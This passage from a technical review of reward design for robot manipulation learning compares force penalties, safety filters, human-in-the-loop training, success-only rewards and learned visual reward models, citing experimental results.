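Because the penalty alone prevented learning in simulation, the researchers added a bonus for touches whose penalty the program predicted badly, to encourage exploration of light contact. With the bonus, the simulated hand learned as fast as it had without the penalty, and with less impact. The researchers repeated the experiment on a physical Shadow Hand, with three runs of 25,000 steps for each reward. The hand again failed to learn with the penalty alone, but learned to press the block when the bonus was added.

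Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, varied the weight on four simulated ManiSkill tasks. Their reward is

(1 − w) × task terms + w × behaviour terms

where the behaviour terms discourage effort, abrupt changes of action and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. With w at 0.25, ordinary training succeeded 62.1% of the time. When they trained on the task terms first and then raised w gradually to 0.25, success was 97.6%.

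Both methods ended with the same reward function, but the two-stage method also earned more of that reward, averaging 0.349 compared with 0.282, so ordinary training had missed a better policy. At w = 0.75, both methods fell to nearly 0% success, even though the two-stage method learned the task first. This suggests that inaction had become the best policy, but Freitag and colleagues didn't compute the best policy to check. They used only three random seeds per setting.

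Penalties that start only beyond a threshold may be easier to tune. *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested smoothness penalties with weights of 0.02, 0.2 and 2 on a flying robot. The larger weights prevented learning, and even with 0.02, learning became unstable late in training. With a threshold, weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 all gave similar task reward and smoothness.

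### What force penalties do on a real arm

Noseworthy and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time and tested the resulting policies on a physical Franka, with 45 trials for each combination of method and task. The next table compares the full method with a version without the excess-force penalty and a version without dynamics randomisation, which varies friction, mass and controller settings between training episodes so that the policy doesn't depend on one set of values. For the version without the penalty, the table shows results at the same controller stiffness as the full method.

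| | Full method | No force penalty | No randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg: success | 84% | 71% | 91% |
| Peg: mean force | 5.5 N | 10.7 N | 6.3 N |
| Gear: success | 98% | 73% | 87% |
| Gear: mean force | 8.0 N | 9.5 N | 7.2 N |
| Nut: success | 69% | Nut always slipped | 56% |

The penalty made the arm gentler and more successful, because hard contact pushes parts out of the gripper. The increase in success for pegs could be due to chance, but the increase for gears is more than three times its standard error. Using a softer controller instead of the penalty lowered mean force to about 7 N, but success was still only 64% for pegs and 82% for gears.

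The right force limit depends on the task, and a single limit can't both keep contact light while the parts line up and allow a hard push afterwards. Noseworthy and colleagues made the limit an input to the policy and varied it during training, so that an operator can change it later without retraining. For a snap-fit buckle that needs 15 N to close, they started at 7.5 N and added 5 N after each attempt that the policy classified as a failure. The arm closed the buckle in all ten tests, nine times on the third attempt. When the limit was high enough from the start and the starting positions were more varied, it succeeded in only six of ten tests, apparently because the part slipped in the gripper.

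In *ContactRL* (2025), Mulkana, Yu and colleagues trained a simulated UR3e arm to pick a small object out of a person's palm. They tried several sets of reward weights and counted how often the arm pressed on the hand with more than 50 N. It did so in 52% of episodes with no force term and 13% with a force weight of 1, with no change in completion time. A weight of 2 made the arm overly cautious. Their final version kept that weight but added terms for smoothness and for slowing down near the hand, which reduced the rate of presses above 50 N to 0.2%.

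The published formula suggests why the first force term wasn't enough. Touching the object gives a bonus of 500, and with a force weight of 1 the force term adds 50 − F, where F is the contact force in newtons. A 60 N blow therefore receives 490 and a 10 N touch receives 540. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 540 that arrives ten steps later is worth about 488, so a hard, fast approach is worth about as much as a gentle one that takes ten more steps.

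### Contact goals and object goals on a humanoid

Lin and colleagues give formulas for the contact goals and object goals described earlier. They place markers on the surface of the simulated object at the points where contact would be useful. The contact reward is

r_contact = Σᵢ [1 ÷ (1 + αdᵢᴸ) + 1 ÷ (1 + βdᵢᴿ)]

where dᵢᴸ is the distance from the left hand's fingertip i to the nearest marker for that hand, dᵢᴿ is the same for the right hand, and α and β set how quickly the reward falls with distance. If α were 50 per metre, for example, a fingertip would earn 1 at a marker, 0.5 at 2 cm and 0.17 at 10 cm.

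For grasping an object and for lifting a large box, the full reward is r_contact + r_goal, where r_goal is the object-goal penalty. Handing a block from one hand to the other uses a switch, a, that changes from 0 to 1 when the second hand should take over:

r = (1 − a)(r_contact,A + r_goal,A) + a(r_contact,B + r_goal,B)

A and B stand for the hand and the target in each stage. The policy also receives a bonus for finishing each stage, with larger bonuses for later stages. Without these bonuses, reaching the second stage could reduce the reward, because the new hand starts far from its markers.

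These formulas measure distance, so they don't specify how hard the fingers should press. They also contain no penalty for force, torque or jerky motion. Several fingertips can earn full reward at the same marker.

The next table gives results for each task. Each setting had ten training runs, and a run counts as successful if its policy completed more than 60% of simulated episodes. The real-robot figures are for the best policy on a Fourier GR1 humanoid, averaged over several test objects with ten trials each.

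| Task | Successful runs, starting from recorded hand poses | Successful runs without them | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object and move it to a goal | 80% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Lift a large box with both hands | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Hand a block from one hand to the other | 30% | 0% | 52.5% |

To test the contact reward, Lin and colleagues moved the markers on the box. With markers at the centres of the left and right sides, the hands pressed on the sides. Markers at the top and bottom, or along the bottom edges, led to different grips. Designers can therefore choose the grip by choosing where to place the markers. The experiment included no other dense reward for comparison, so it doesn't show that contact goals work better.

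### Hard limits instead of penalties

Even with a penalty for bad behaviour, a policy may still behave badly if doing so earns more reward than the penalty takes away. Constrained reinforcement learning instead maximises the return while keeping some quantity, such as force, within a limit. A common version, the Lagrangian method, automatically raises the penalty's weight while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) defines the whole task as a set of constraints, so the algorithm finds all the weights.

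The designer still has to choose the limits. Freitag and colleagues point out that smoothness and energy use have no natural limit, since smoother motion and lower energy use are simply better. Huang and colleagues object to a fixed limit on motor torque because some tasks, such as hammering a nail, need a brief burst of force that would be undesirable at any other moment.

Many constrained methods also limit unsafe behaviour only on average. If the limit is an average of 1 unit of excess force per episode, a policy can meet it with 99 harmless episodes and one that has 100 units. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* that these methods are designed to produce a safe policy by the end of training but often break the limits before then, which makes them unsuitable for learning on a real robot.

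In Mulkana and colleagues' simulated handovers, two constrained methods succeeded in 33% and 56% of episodes, compared with about 87% for their own reward. However, they chose their reward weights by comparing several versions on this task, and they don't describe a similar search for the constrained methods.

A safety filter checks each action and changes any that would break a limit. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a filter based on a control barrier function, h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter lets h shrink no faster than a constant α times its current value. If h is the distance to a glass and α is 2 per second, a gripper 10 cm away may approach at up to 20 cm/s, and one that is 1 cm away at up to 2 cm/s. If the policy outputs a speed of 50 cm/s at 10 cm, the filter reduces it to 20 cm/s.

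Yang and colleagues apply the filter during training and add a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, so the policy learns to choose safe actions itself. They tested the parts separately on a simulated point that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

| Used in training | Filter on afterwards | Filter off afterwards |
|---|---|---|
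| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

A policy trained with only the filter came to depend on it, and without it did worse than a policy trained with no protection. With the filter off, nearly all of the benefit came from the penalty. Combining the two helped more clearly when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the motion, with 91.7% success compared with 87.6% for the penalty alone. They then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to avoid obstacles and climb stairs, and the real robot did both without a filter. They leave tasks that combine walking with manipulation to future work.

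Three manipulation studies tested related methods, but none trained a policy with a filter and then measured what happened without it. Liu and colleagues transformed the action space so that any action the policy chose kept the robot within its limits, and their arm continued learning air hockey on real hardware. Their method requires a model of how the robot moves, and the limits must be written as smooth functions. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) limited the force along each axis while a real UR3e arm learned to assemble an industrial connector, and tightened the limit once the arm touched something. Mulkana and colleagues added a filter only after training, and the forces stayed below 10 N in 360 handovers with 12 people.

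Contact force is also harder to limit exactly than distance. Mulkana and colleagues' filter limits the gripper's kinetic energy to 0.30 joules, which for their gripper means a speed of about 0.8 m/s. They say this keeps the force under 50 N. But stopping the gripper at that energy takes an average force of 50 N over 6 mm and 100 N over 3 mm, so whether the force stays under 50 N depends on how far the hand gives way.

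He and Deng (2026) treat limits on stiffness and force differently in *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion*, where a simulated arm inserts a peg at an angle. The controller sets its own stiffness, so it can guarantee that the stiffness stays within a permitted range. The force also depends on friction and alignment, so the policy has to learn to respect the force limit through the reward. The learned policy inserted the peg without exceeding the force limit in 85.8% of trials, compared with 50.1% for a fixed, mid-range stiffness.

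### Telling a bad reward from a bad simulator

When a real arm misbehaves, for example by slamming into a part, an engineer can start by running the same policy in simulation from the same starting position. If the simulated arm also slams into the part and still earns a high return, the reward permits the behaviour. If the simulated arm touches the part gently, the likely cause is the simulator or the sensors.

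This check can mislead when an inaccurate simulator leaves out the drawbacks of an action. Jitter may earn reward in simulation only because the simulated motors respond instantly. Adding a penalty would reduce the jitter, but simulating a realistic motor delay might too. Overlapping parts, described earlier, cause a similar confusion.

A more reliable experiment is to train policies with two rewards in two versions of the simulator, one calibrated to the real robot and one not, and test all four combinations on the robot. If changing the reward fixes the behaviour regardless of which simulator was used for training, the reward was at fault. If only calibration helps, the simulator was at fault. If the behaviour is fixed only when both are changed, testing either change alone would not have revealed the cause.

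Lin and colleagues varied the simulator's settings while keeping the reward fixed. Their calibration program sends the same joint commands to the real robot and to many simulated copies with different settings, then keeps the copy whose joint movements best match the real robot's. They trained ten policies with the best settings, ten with middling ones and ten with the worst. On the real robot, eight policies from the first group grasped the object, three from the second and none from the third. An engineer who saw only the third group might have rewritten the reward, even though it was good enough when the simulator was well calibrated.

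The policies' sensory input had a similarly large effect. With a depth image and an estimate of the object's position, they picked up the object in all ten trials of every task. With the depth image alone, they picked it up in two of ten trials of the grasping task and in no trials of the other tasks.

Noseworthy and colleagues came closer to the full experiment by removing the force penalty and the randomised dynamics separately, though they did not remove both at once. For gears, success fell by 25 percentage points without the penalty and by 11 without the randomisation, so the reward term mattered more at that controller setting. In further peg tests at five controller settings, performance was less consistent without randomisation, so a comparison at one setting can understate how much the simulator contributes to the problem.

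## Robot training with demonstrations and a success signal

Training directly on a physical robot avoids simulator errors, but reward code then can't look up exact object positions. One response is to drop the dense reward and reward only success. This may be enough to improve a policy that starts from human demonstrations or a large pretrained model, because such a policy already succeeds some of the time.

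If a policy that has copied demonstrations succeeds 5% of the time, it will succeed about 50 times in 1,000 episodes, compared with one in two million for the untrained arm in the earlier illustration. Hand-written reward terms for reaching and lifting are therefore much less necessary. A reward for success alone also has no per-step bonus that an arm can collect by hovering.

### How HIL-SERL trains a robot arm

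Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe HIL-SERL, a system that trains a separate policy for each task on real robot arms. They published the final version in *Science Robotics* in 2025. Training has four parts:

1. An operator steers the arm through the task and collects about 200 examples of success and 1,000 examples of anything else, which takes around five minutes. A neural network learns to tell them apart from camera images. This network is the success classifier, and the robot receives a positive reward only when the classifier detects success.
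2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations of the whole task.
3. The arm practises while the operator watches. If it gets stuck or heads for a position it can't recover from, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse, corrects it and hands back control.
4. A learning algorithm updates the policy during practice. Half of each batch of data comes from demonstrations and corrections, and the other half comes from practice, including the corrections made during it.

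The algorithm is off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions the current policy didn't choose. It can therefore use the operator's actions and reuse data from earlier practice many times. Learning to insert a memory card took 32,000 steps at ten steps a second, or about 53 minutes of movement.

The operator corrects the arm often at first and eventually not at all. Luo and colleagues advise against long takeovers that end in success, especially early in training. Such takeovers cause the algorithm to overestimate how well the arm will do from the positions it reaches, and training can become unstable.

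### Tasks, training times and success rates

The next table compares HIL-SERL with policies that learned only by imitation. For most tasks, the imitation policies had the same number of practice episodes and a similar number of corrections, so HIL-SERL's advantage doesn't come from extra human help. For the whip and pan tasks, where corrections are impractical, the imitation policies learned from 50 and 200 demonstrations, respectively. Luo and colleagues tested each policy 100 times.

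| Task | Training, hours | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds, imitation | Seconds, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 | 26% | 100% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Fit the top panel of a shelf | 1 | 35% | 100% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Fit a car dashboard part with two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 100% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
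| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whip one block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% | – | – |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 100% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

The training time of 1 to 2.5 hours given in the abstract excludes the timing belt. A perfect score in 100 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The starting positions varied little, by 4 cm in each horizontal direction for the memory card. Luo and colleagues didn't test the policies in unstructured surroundings.

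The reward has no term for speed, but the discount factor of 0.97 used for the memory card makes success after 4.8 seconds worth almost three times as much as success after 8.3 seconds. Imitation has no comparable mechanism for making the robot faster than the operator.

Luo and colleagues also removed parts of the human help on three tasks:

| Human help | Memory card | Dashboard | Pan |
|---|---|---|---|
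| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Demonstrations and corrections | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Demonstrations and a success signal were enough for the pan task but not for the dashboard task, even with about ten times the usual number of demonstrations. A human correction shows the arm how to move from a position where it is stuck to one where it can finish. An engineer would otherwise try to give this kind of guidance with a reward term for carrying or aligning, so the corrections in HIL-SERL replace part of the dense reward.

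The experiments did not include a hand-shaped reward for comparison. They show that a success signal can be enough for difficult tasks on real hardware, but not whether a good dense reward would have shortened the training.

### How reliable a success classifier has to be

HIL-SERL's classifiers were generally more than 95% accurate on test images. But a classifier runs at every step, so small error rates add up. If it wrongly detected success in 1% of images that show a failure, and these errors were independent, an attempt of 100 steps with no success would have a 63% chance of earning a reward.

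Real errors are more likely to cluster in particular views, and a policy can learn to produce those views, as in the earlier case of the gripper in front of the camera. Luo and colleagues collected extra examples of wrong detections where necessary. Their operator also watched the arm throughout training and could have noticed if it was earning rewards without completing the task.

*AtomicRL*, the system for long manipulation tasks described earlier, uses a stricter rule. Its detector counts a stage as complete only after several consecutive positive detections, and only if a separate progress estimate is also high. On 500 test recordings, about 4% of the completions it reported were false, and it missed about 11% of the real ones. False completions are usually more harmful than missed ones because they reward failures.

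### Pretrained policies with a reward of 0 or 1

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. It first learns from images, text and robot recordings, and then usually from demonstrations of the specific tasks it will perform. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) added reinforcement learning as a further stage. For every task, the reward was 1 if an attempt completed the task and 0 otherwise.

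The algorithm runs eight attempts from the same starting scene. It scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight succeed, each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, so the program discards it and runs more attempts.

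| Test | Demonstrations only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 40 LIBERO tasks, 50 demonstrations each | 91.0% | 99.1% |
| 40 LIBERO tasks, one demonstration each | 48.9% | 96.9% |
| 12 RoboTwin 2.0 tasks, 1,000 demonstrations each | 38.3% | 68.8% |
| 4 tasks on real arms | 17.5% | 38.5% |

LIBERO and RoboTwin 2.0 are sets of simulated tasks, and the RoboTwin 2.0 tasks use two arms. On LIBERO, one demonstration per task plus practice beat 50 demonstrations without practice. This strongly supports the view that a policy with some initial ability can learn from a success signal alone.

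Policies trained only in simulation were tested on the real arms, with 50 trials per task. Success rates rose on all four tasks, but only to 10% for placing a cup and 14% for picking up a bottle. Differences between the simulated and real scenes probably explain much of this low success, and a better reward wouldn't remove them.

Exploration made a large difference even with this simple reward. On LIBERO's ten long tasks, Li and colleagues tried discarding groups of attempts that all had the same outcome, allowing larger increases in the probability of rare actions, and choosing actions more randomly during training. Each change raised success by 10 to 15 percentage points.

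Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, uses a different method called RECAP in *π*0.6* (2025). According to *AtomicRL*, the method combines expert demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections. According to *ExToken* (2026), a value function trained on recorded attempts estimates whether each action was better or worse than expected, and the policy then learns by imitating both good and bad actions, labelled accordingly. At run time, the policy receives the "better" label, so it favours such actions.

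Suppose an arm picks up a shirt well but later drops it. Copying only successful attempts would discard the whole recording, while RECAP can keep the pick-up as a good example and mark the drop as a bad one. The value function gives feedback on individual actions that an engineer might otherwise have tried to write into a dense reward. Its estimates must be accurate enough to tell the pick-up from the drop.

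### When the starting policy rarely succeeds

Li and colleagues tested how much initial ability their method needs by varying the number of demonstrations for five RoboTwin tasks. Without demonstrations, the pretrained model's success rate was 0% both before and after reinforcement learning. The next table gives success rates before and after reinforcement learning for three of the tasks and the average of all five.

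| Task | 100 demonstrations: before | After | 1,000 demonstrations: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a can next to a pot | 9.4% | 51.6% | 28.1% | 61.2% |
| Place a phone on a stand | 10.1% | 18.8% | 17.1% | 39.6% |
| Pick up two bottles | 1.2% | 4.3% | 29.7% | 68.3% |
| Average of five tasks | 7.3% | 25.4% | 28.2% | 50.4% |

The groups of eight help explain the result for the bottles. If every starting scene has a success rate of 1.2%, only about 9% of groups contain a success, and the program discards the rest. At 29.7%, about 94% of groups contain both successes and failures.

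Factors other than the starting success rate also matter. With 100 demonstrations, the can and phone tasks started at almost the same success rate, but the can task ended far higher. This may be partly because the can task allowed an easier method that the demonstrations didn't show.

Pretraining alone therefore may not be enough to make a success signal usable. In these tests, the model also needed demonstrations of the same task in the same simulator.

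### A teacher that guides exploration

*Refined Policy Distillation* (Jülg, Burgard and Walter, 2025) used a pretrained model as the teacher for a smaller policy trained from scratch with PPO. Training added a penalty on the squared difference between the smaller policy's action and the teacher's. The smaller policy could still depart from the teacher if that earned enough extra reward.

They compared this method with ordinary PPO on six simulated tasks from ManiSkill2, with five runs each. The sparse reward was 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 at other steps. PPO failed to learn most of the tasks from this reward, and the policy trained with a teacher did better on all six. The teacher succeeded 0% of the time at standing a peg upright, 1% at stacking a cube and 9% at picking one up. It could still be useful, because a policy that brings the gripper to the cube and then fumbles the grasp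 has already done much of the exploration.

This result counts against using a success signal with an untrained policy but supports using one with a guided policy. The guided policies also learned faster than PPO when both had dense rewards, so the teacher provided something those rewards didn't.

Hand-written rewards may still have influenced the new policy. Jülg and colleagues fine-tuned the teacher on the benchmark's demonstrations, which came from policies trained by reinforcement learning. Those policies probably learned from the benchmark's dense rewards. If so, the engineers' reward shaping affected the new policy indirectly, through the demonstrations.

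A poor teacher can also hinder learning. Two tasks outside the teacher's training data required the arm to move a cube with a tool, but the teacher didn't use the tool. With a dense reward that required tool use, the policy trained with the teacher failed to learn, and ordinary PPO did better.

### Whether intermediate rewards still speed up training

The best evidence that they do comes from comparisons that start from the same policy and change only the reward. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared a success reward alone with the same reward plus potential-based shaping. The potential was a trained model's estimate of task progress from camera images. In simulation, each run started from a frozen pretrained policy, and a second policy learned to adjust its actions. On physical Franka arms, they measured success after 30 minutes of training, with three runs per task.

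| Tasks | Success reward alone | With shaping |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, different positions | 36.8% | 46.9% |
| LIBERO, different objects | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| LIBERO, different goals | 66.4% | 76.3% |
| LIBERO, long tasks | 26.8% | 54.6% |
| Three insertion tasks on real arms | 23.3% | 60.0% |
| Three other tasks on real arms | 66.7% | 90.0% |

Shaping helped in every row, and most on long tasks and precise insertions. However, a 30-minute limit favours whichever method learns fastest. In a separate test, Nie and colleagues trained the arm to insert a plug until it succeeded ten times in a row. This took 15 minutes with shaping and about 45 without it. There was only one run of each, but the result suggests that the success reward was slow rather than inadequate.

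The shaping term came from a trained model, so these results don't show that an engineer should write one by hand. Not every intermediate reward helped, either. On two of the four LIBERO sets, neither of the other two learned rewards in the comparison beat the success reward alone.

*AtomicRL* compares rewards at different levels of detail on LIBERO's ten long tasks, and also tests a change to how the algorithm assigns credit. Suppose an arm has to put two objects in a box, places one correctly and drops the other. With only a final success reward, the whole attempt earns nothing, so training can make the correct placement less likely too. The modified algorithm, SAPO, reduces how much a failure in one stage lowers the scores of actions in stages already completed.

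These tests started from a deliberately weak policy with fewer demonstrations than in the main experiments:

| Reward | Ordinary PPO | With SAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the whole task | 78.2% | 87.8% |
| Completion of each stage | 80.2% | 89.4% |
| Dense progress reward | 81.8% | 89.0% |
| Dense progress reward, faded out during training | Not tested | 89.6% |

*AtomicRL* reports that dense rewards speed up early learning but can later lead the policy to pursue small gains in progress instead of finishing the task. Fading them out is meant to prevent this while keeping the early speedup. Adding a method that concentrates practice on the weakest stages raised the success rate further, to 91.2%.

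The evidence for that account is thin. Stage rewards scored 0.4 points higher than the dense reward with SAPO, but 1.6 points lower with ordinary PPO. Fading out the dense reward added 0.6 points. If each figure comes from 500 trials, as in the main LIBERO tests, the standard error of the difference between two figures is about 2 points, before counting variation between training runs. The table doesn't establish which of the intermediate rewards is best.

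The 9.6-point gain from SAPO with the success reward is much larger than chance would easily explain, and larger than the 3.6 points that ordinary PPO gained from the dense reward. But SAPO requires information about where each stage ends and whether the arm completed it. Information about intermediate stages therefore still helped, although it went into the algorithm rather than the reward.

With more demonstrations, the choice mattered less. Starting from 86.5%, the full system reached 98.8% on the same long tasks, and ordinary PPO reached 94.8%. Li and colleagues, also starting from 86.5% with the same type of pretrained model, reached 98.5% with a reward of 0 or 1. The training procedures differed, but this result suggests that intermediate rewards can raise final success only slightly on this benchmark.

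Harder tasks leave more room for improvement. On CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, the full system completed five tasks in a row 80.1% of the time, compared with 70.6% for PPO and 45.3% before reinforcement learning. On a real robot, success averaged 69.3% for the full system, 61.3% for PPO and 48.0% before reinforcement learning, with only 25 trials per task. These comparisons change several parts of the method at once, so they can't isolate the effect of the reward. Other researchers are also adding intermediate feedback to pretrained policies. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three such methods, RFTF, SRPO and EVOLVE-VLA, which reward progress or supply other dense rewards.

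### What a success signal leaves unspecified

In Li and colleagues' can task, every demonstration showed the arm grasping the can, lifting it and setting it down beside the pot. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can across the table instead. It learned the same shortcut when it had to put one object beside another. Li and colleagues call this "pushcut" and present it as a useful discovery.

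Pushing and grasping both earn a reward of 1, so training favours whichever succeeds more often, and pushing avoids a difficult grasp. Pushing may be the better method on an empty table, but it could be unacceptable with an open can or a glass in the way. The reward would be the same in both cases.

The demonstrations contained information about the preferred method, but the policy lost it during practice. Li and colleagues had removed a standard penalty for moving away from the starting policy because it could limit exploration. Keeping the penalty might have preserved the grasp, but it might also have preserved the starting policy's mistakes.

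The success test for the two tool tasks in Jülg and colleagues' tests has a similar gap, because it checks only the cube's distance from its goal. The fine-tuned teacher therefore passed 10% and 12% of the time by moving the cube without the tool, and the small policy then learned that shortcut from the sparse reward. The benchmark's dense reward accounts for tool use, so it describes these tasks better than the success test does.

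A success signal discourages rough handling only when rough handling causes failure. In HIL-SERL's memory card task, too much force tilts the card in the gripper and ruins the insertion, so the signal discourages excessive force. The Jenga test requires the tower to remain standing, so toppling it, an important side effect, counts as failure. Neither test would penalise a motion that wears out the gripper but still completes the task.

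Luo and colleagues dealt with some of these problems outside the success signal. For contact tasks, a low-level controller limits how hard the arm can push, even when the policy chooses random actions. For tasks that involve grasping, they added a small penalty for operating the gripper, to discourage needless opening and closing. HIL-SERL therefore still has a very simple hand-written reward term.

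RECAP's labels can also affect how the robot moves. A program can strengthen the "better" label's influence when the policy runs, but *π*0.6* warns that strengthening it too much can push actions to the extremes of their range and make the robot's movements aggressive.

### Where the work goes

Training without a dense reward requires other human work. Each new HIL-SERL task starts from scratch, so someone has to choose and crop the camera views, collect images for the classifier, record demonstrations and supervise the arm for an hour or more. After each attempt, a script or a person has to return the objects to their starting positions. In the memory-card task, someone also occasionally put the card back in a fixture so that the arm could grasp it again.

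Simulation makes resets and success checks easy to repeat, but people still have to build them. Li and colleagues used 1,000 demonstrations per task for their main RoboTwin results. *AtomicRL* used 100 for each real task, and its stage detector learned from 150 recordings that a language model had labelled and people had corrected. Nie and colleagues needed about a minute of labelling per real task, but their reward model had already been trained on roughly 20,000 hours of robot and human video.

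Some of this work is easier to delegate or reuse than reward tuning. An operator can demonstrate how to plug in a cable without knowing how discounted rewards accumulate, and a large reward model can serve many tasks. But none of these studies measured how long an engineer takes to write and tune a dense reward for the same task, so they don't establish how much labour the success signal saves.

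## Experiments with learned visual rewards

A visual reward model is a neural network that scores a robot's behaviour from camera images and a written instruction. HIL-SERL's success classifiers each did this for one task. In 2026, several teams released models meant to cover many tasks and robots, so that an engineer can write "open the middle drawer" instead of a reward formula.

### How a network replaces the formula

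A hand-written reward for opening a drawer reads the drawer's position from the simulator, while a visual reward model has to infer it from pixels. Researchers now usually build these models by taking a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text, and training it further on robot videos. Zhang and colleagues point out that a single image may not be enough to judge progress, because progress depends on what happened earlier. An empty gripper above a cube could be about to grasp it or could have just dropped it. Many models therefore take several frames from the attempt so far as input.

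Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained the same base model to give three kinds of output: whether the task is complete, how far it has progressed on a scale from 0 to 1, and which of two frames is closer to the goal. They labeled progress by elapsed time, so a frame 40% of the way through a successful video has a label of 0.4. These labels need no manual annotation, but they increase even during a pause. In simulation, all three outputs improved a policy trained by imitation, and the progress score helped most.

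Progress labels based on elapsed time make sense only for successful attempts, and a model trained only on them can learn that later frames are better whatever the robot does. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Robometer* by training one version of their model only to predict progress in successful videos. On new successful videos, its scores rose almost in step with time, with a correlation of 0.93. But when it ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, its rankings matched the correct order with a Kendall's tau of only 0.31. Training it to compare pairs of videos raised tau to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64.

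### Three models and three benchmarks

In *ROBOREWARD*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score each finished attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Most of their videos showed successes, so they created examples of failure by changing the instruction paired with a video or by cutting successful videos short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. Without these created examples, the average error of the smaller of their two models rose from 0.845 to 1.450 points.

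Robometer gives a progress score and a probability of success for every frame. Its training data include more than a million videos, some of them showing failed attempts. During training, the model compares two videos and predicts which one shows the instruction carried out better. The worse video may be a real failure, a video of a different task, or a successful video played partly in reverse.

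In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that a successful video, even when cut or relabelled, never shows a missed grasp or a dropped object. They simulated these failures, for example by shifting the grasp target so that the fingers closed on air, and labelled each step with a score that falls after the mistake.

| Model | Measure on its own benchmark | Result | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
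| RoboReward 8B | Average error on a scale of 1 to 5 | 0.665 | 0.691 (GPT-5 mini) |
| Robometer | Kendall's tau for ranking attempts | 0.64 | 0.50 (RoboReward 4B) |
| DenseReward | Average error on a scale of 0 to 1 | 0.081 | 0.230 (RoboReward 8B) |

Each model came first on the benchmark that its own designers built. On DenseReward's benchmark, Robometer had the largest error of the eight models tested, at 0.366, behind even general-purpose models not trained to score robots. This result probably reflects the benchmark's labels more than Robometer's ability, since DenseReward learned from labels made with the same rules. Most of the rival models were also from 2025, and newer general-purpose models might do better.

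### What robots learned from the scores

Most of the robot experiments used DSRL, a method that adjusts a pretrained policy's behavior without changing its weights. The policy turns random noise into movements, and DSRL learns which noise to feed it.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues used it to train a WidowX arm on two tasks, and used a person's yes-or-no judgement as the standard of comparison. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google model for robotics. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

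| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward therefore replaced most of the human judgement on the drawer task and less of it on the other task. In simulation, the researchers found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained with it. They concluded that a reward model's accuracy on stored videos is a good guide to how useful it will be in training.

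Liang and colleagues trained a Franka arm, starting from a pretrained policy that succeeded 20% of the time. Success on a simple task rose to 85% within 45 minutes with Robometer's scores, and to 55% with RoboReward's. On a two-stage task, it rose to 70% with Robometer and did not improve with RoboReward. They found that RoboReward often gave its top score to a robot that had picked up the wrong object.

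Their reward at each step was the predicted progress minus 1, and the episode ended once the predicted probability of success passed 0.6. This removes the arm's incentive to wait near the goal instead of finishing. With a discount factor of 0.99, hovering forever at a predicted progress of 0.95 gives a return of −0.05 ÷ 0.01 = −5, while finishing ends the negative rewards. But a false detection of success also ends them, so the arm gains as much from causing one as from doing the task.

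A separate team, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), got less encouraging results with Robometer. In *RARM*, they compared it with a plain success reward and with their own reward model on a two-armed robot. The table gives the number of successes in 30 trials after 90 training episodes.

| Task | Before training | Success reward | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
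| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass an object between hands | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

On the handover task, Robometer did worse than the success reward after 30, 60 and 90 episodes, so a dense learned score can be worse than none. RARM compares short clips of the robot's behaviour with clips from one successful demonstration. It gives a reward of 1 only when it finds a confident match further along the demonstration than any earlier match, so a robot can't collect reward by staying where it is. The comparison favours RARM somewhat, because it had a demonstration of each task and its designers ran the test.

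### Keeping the success reward

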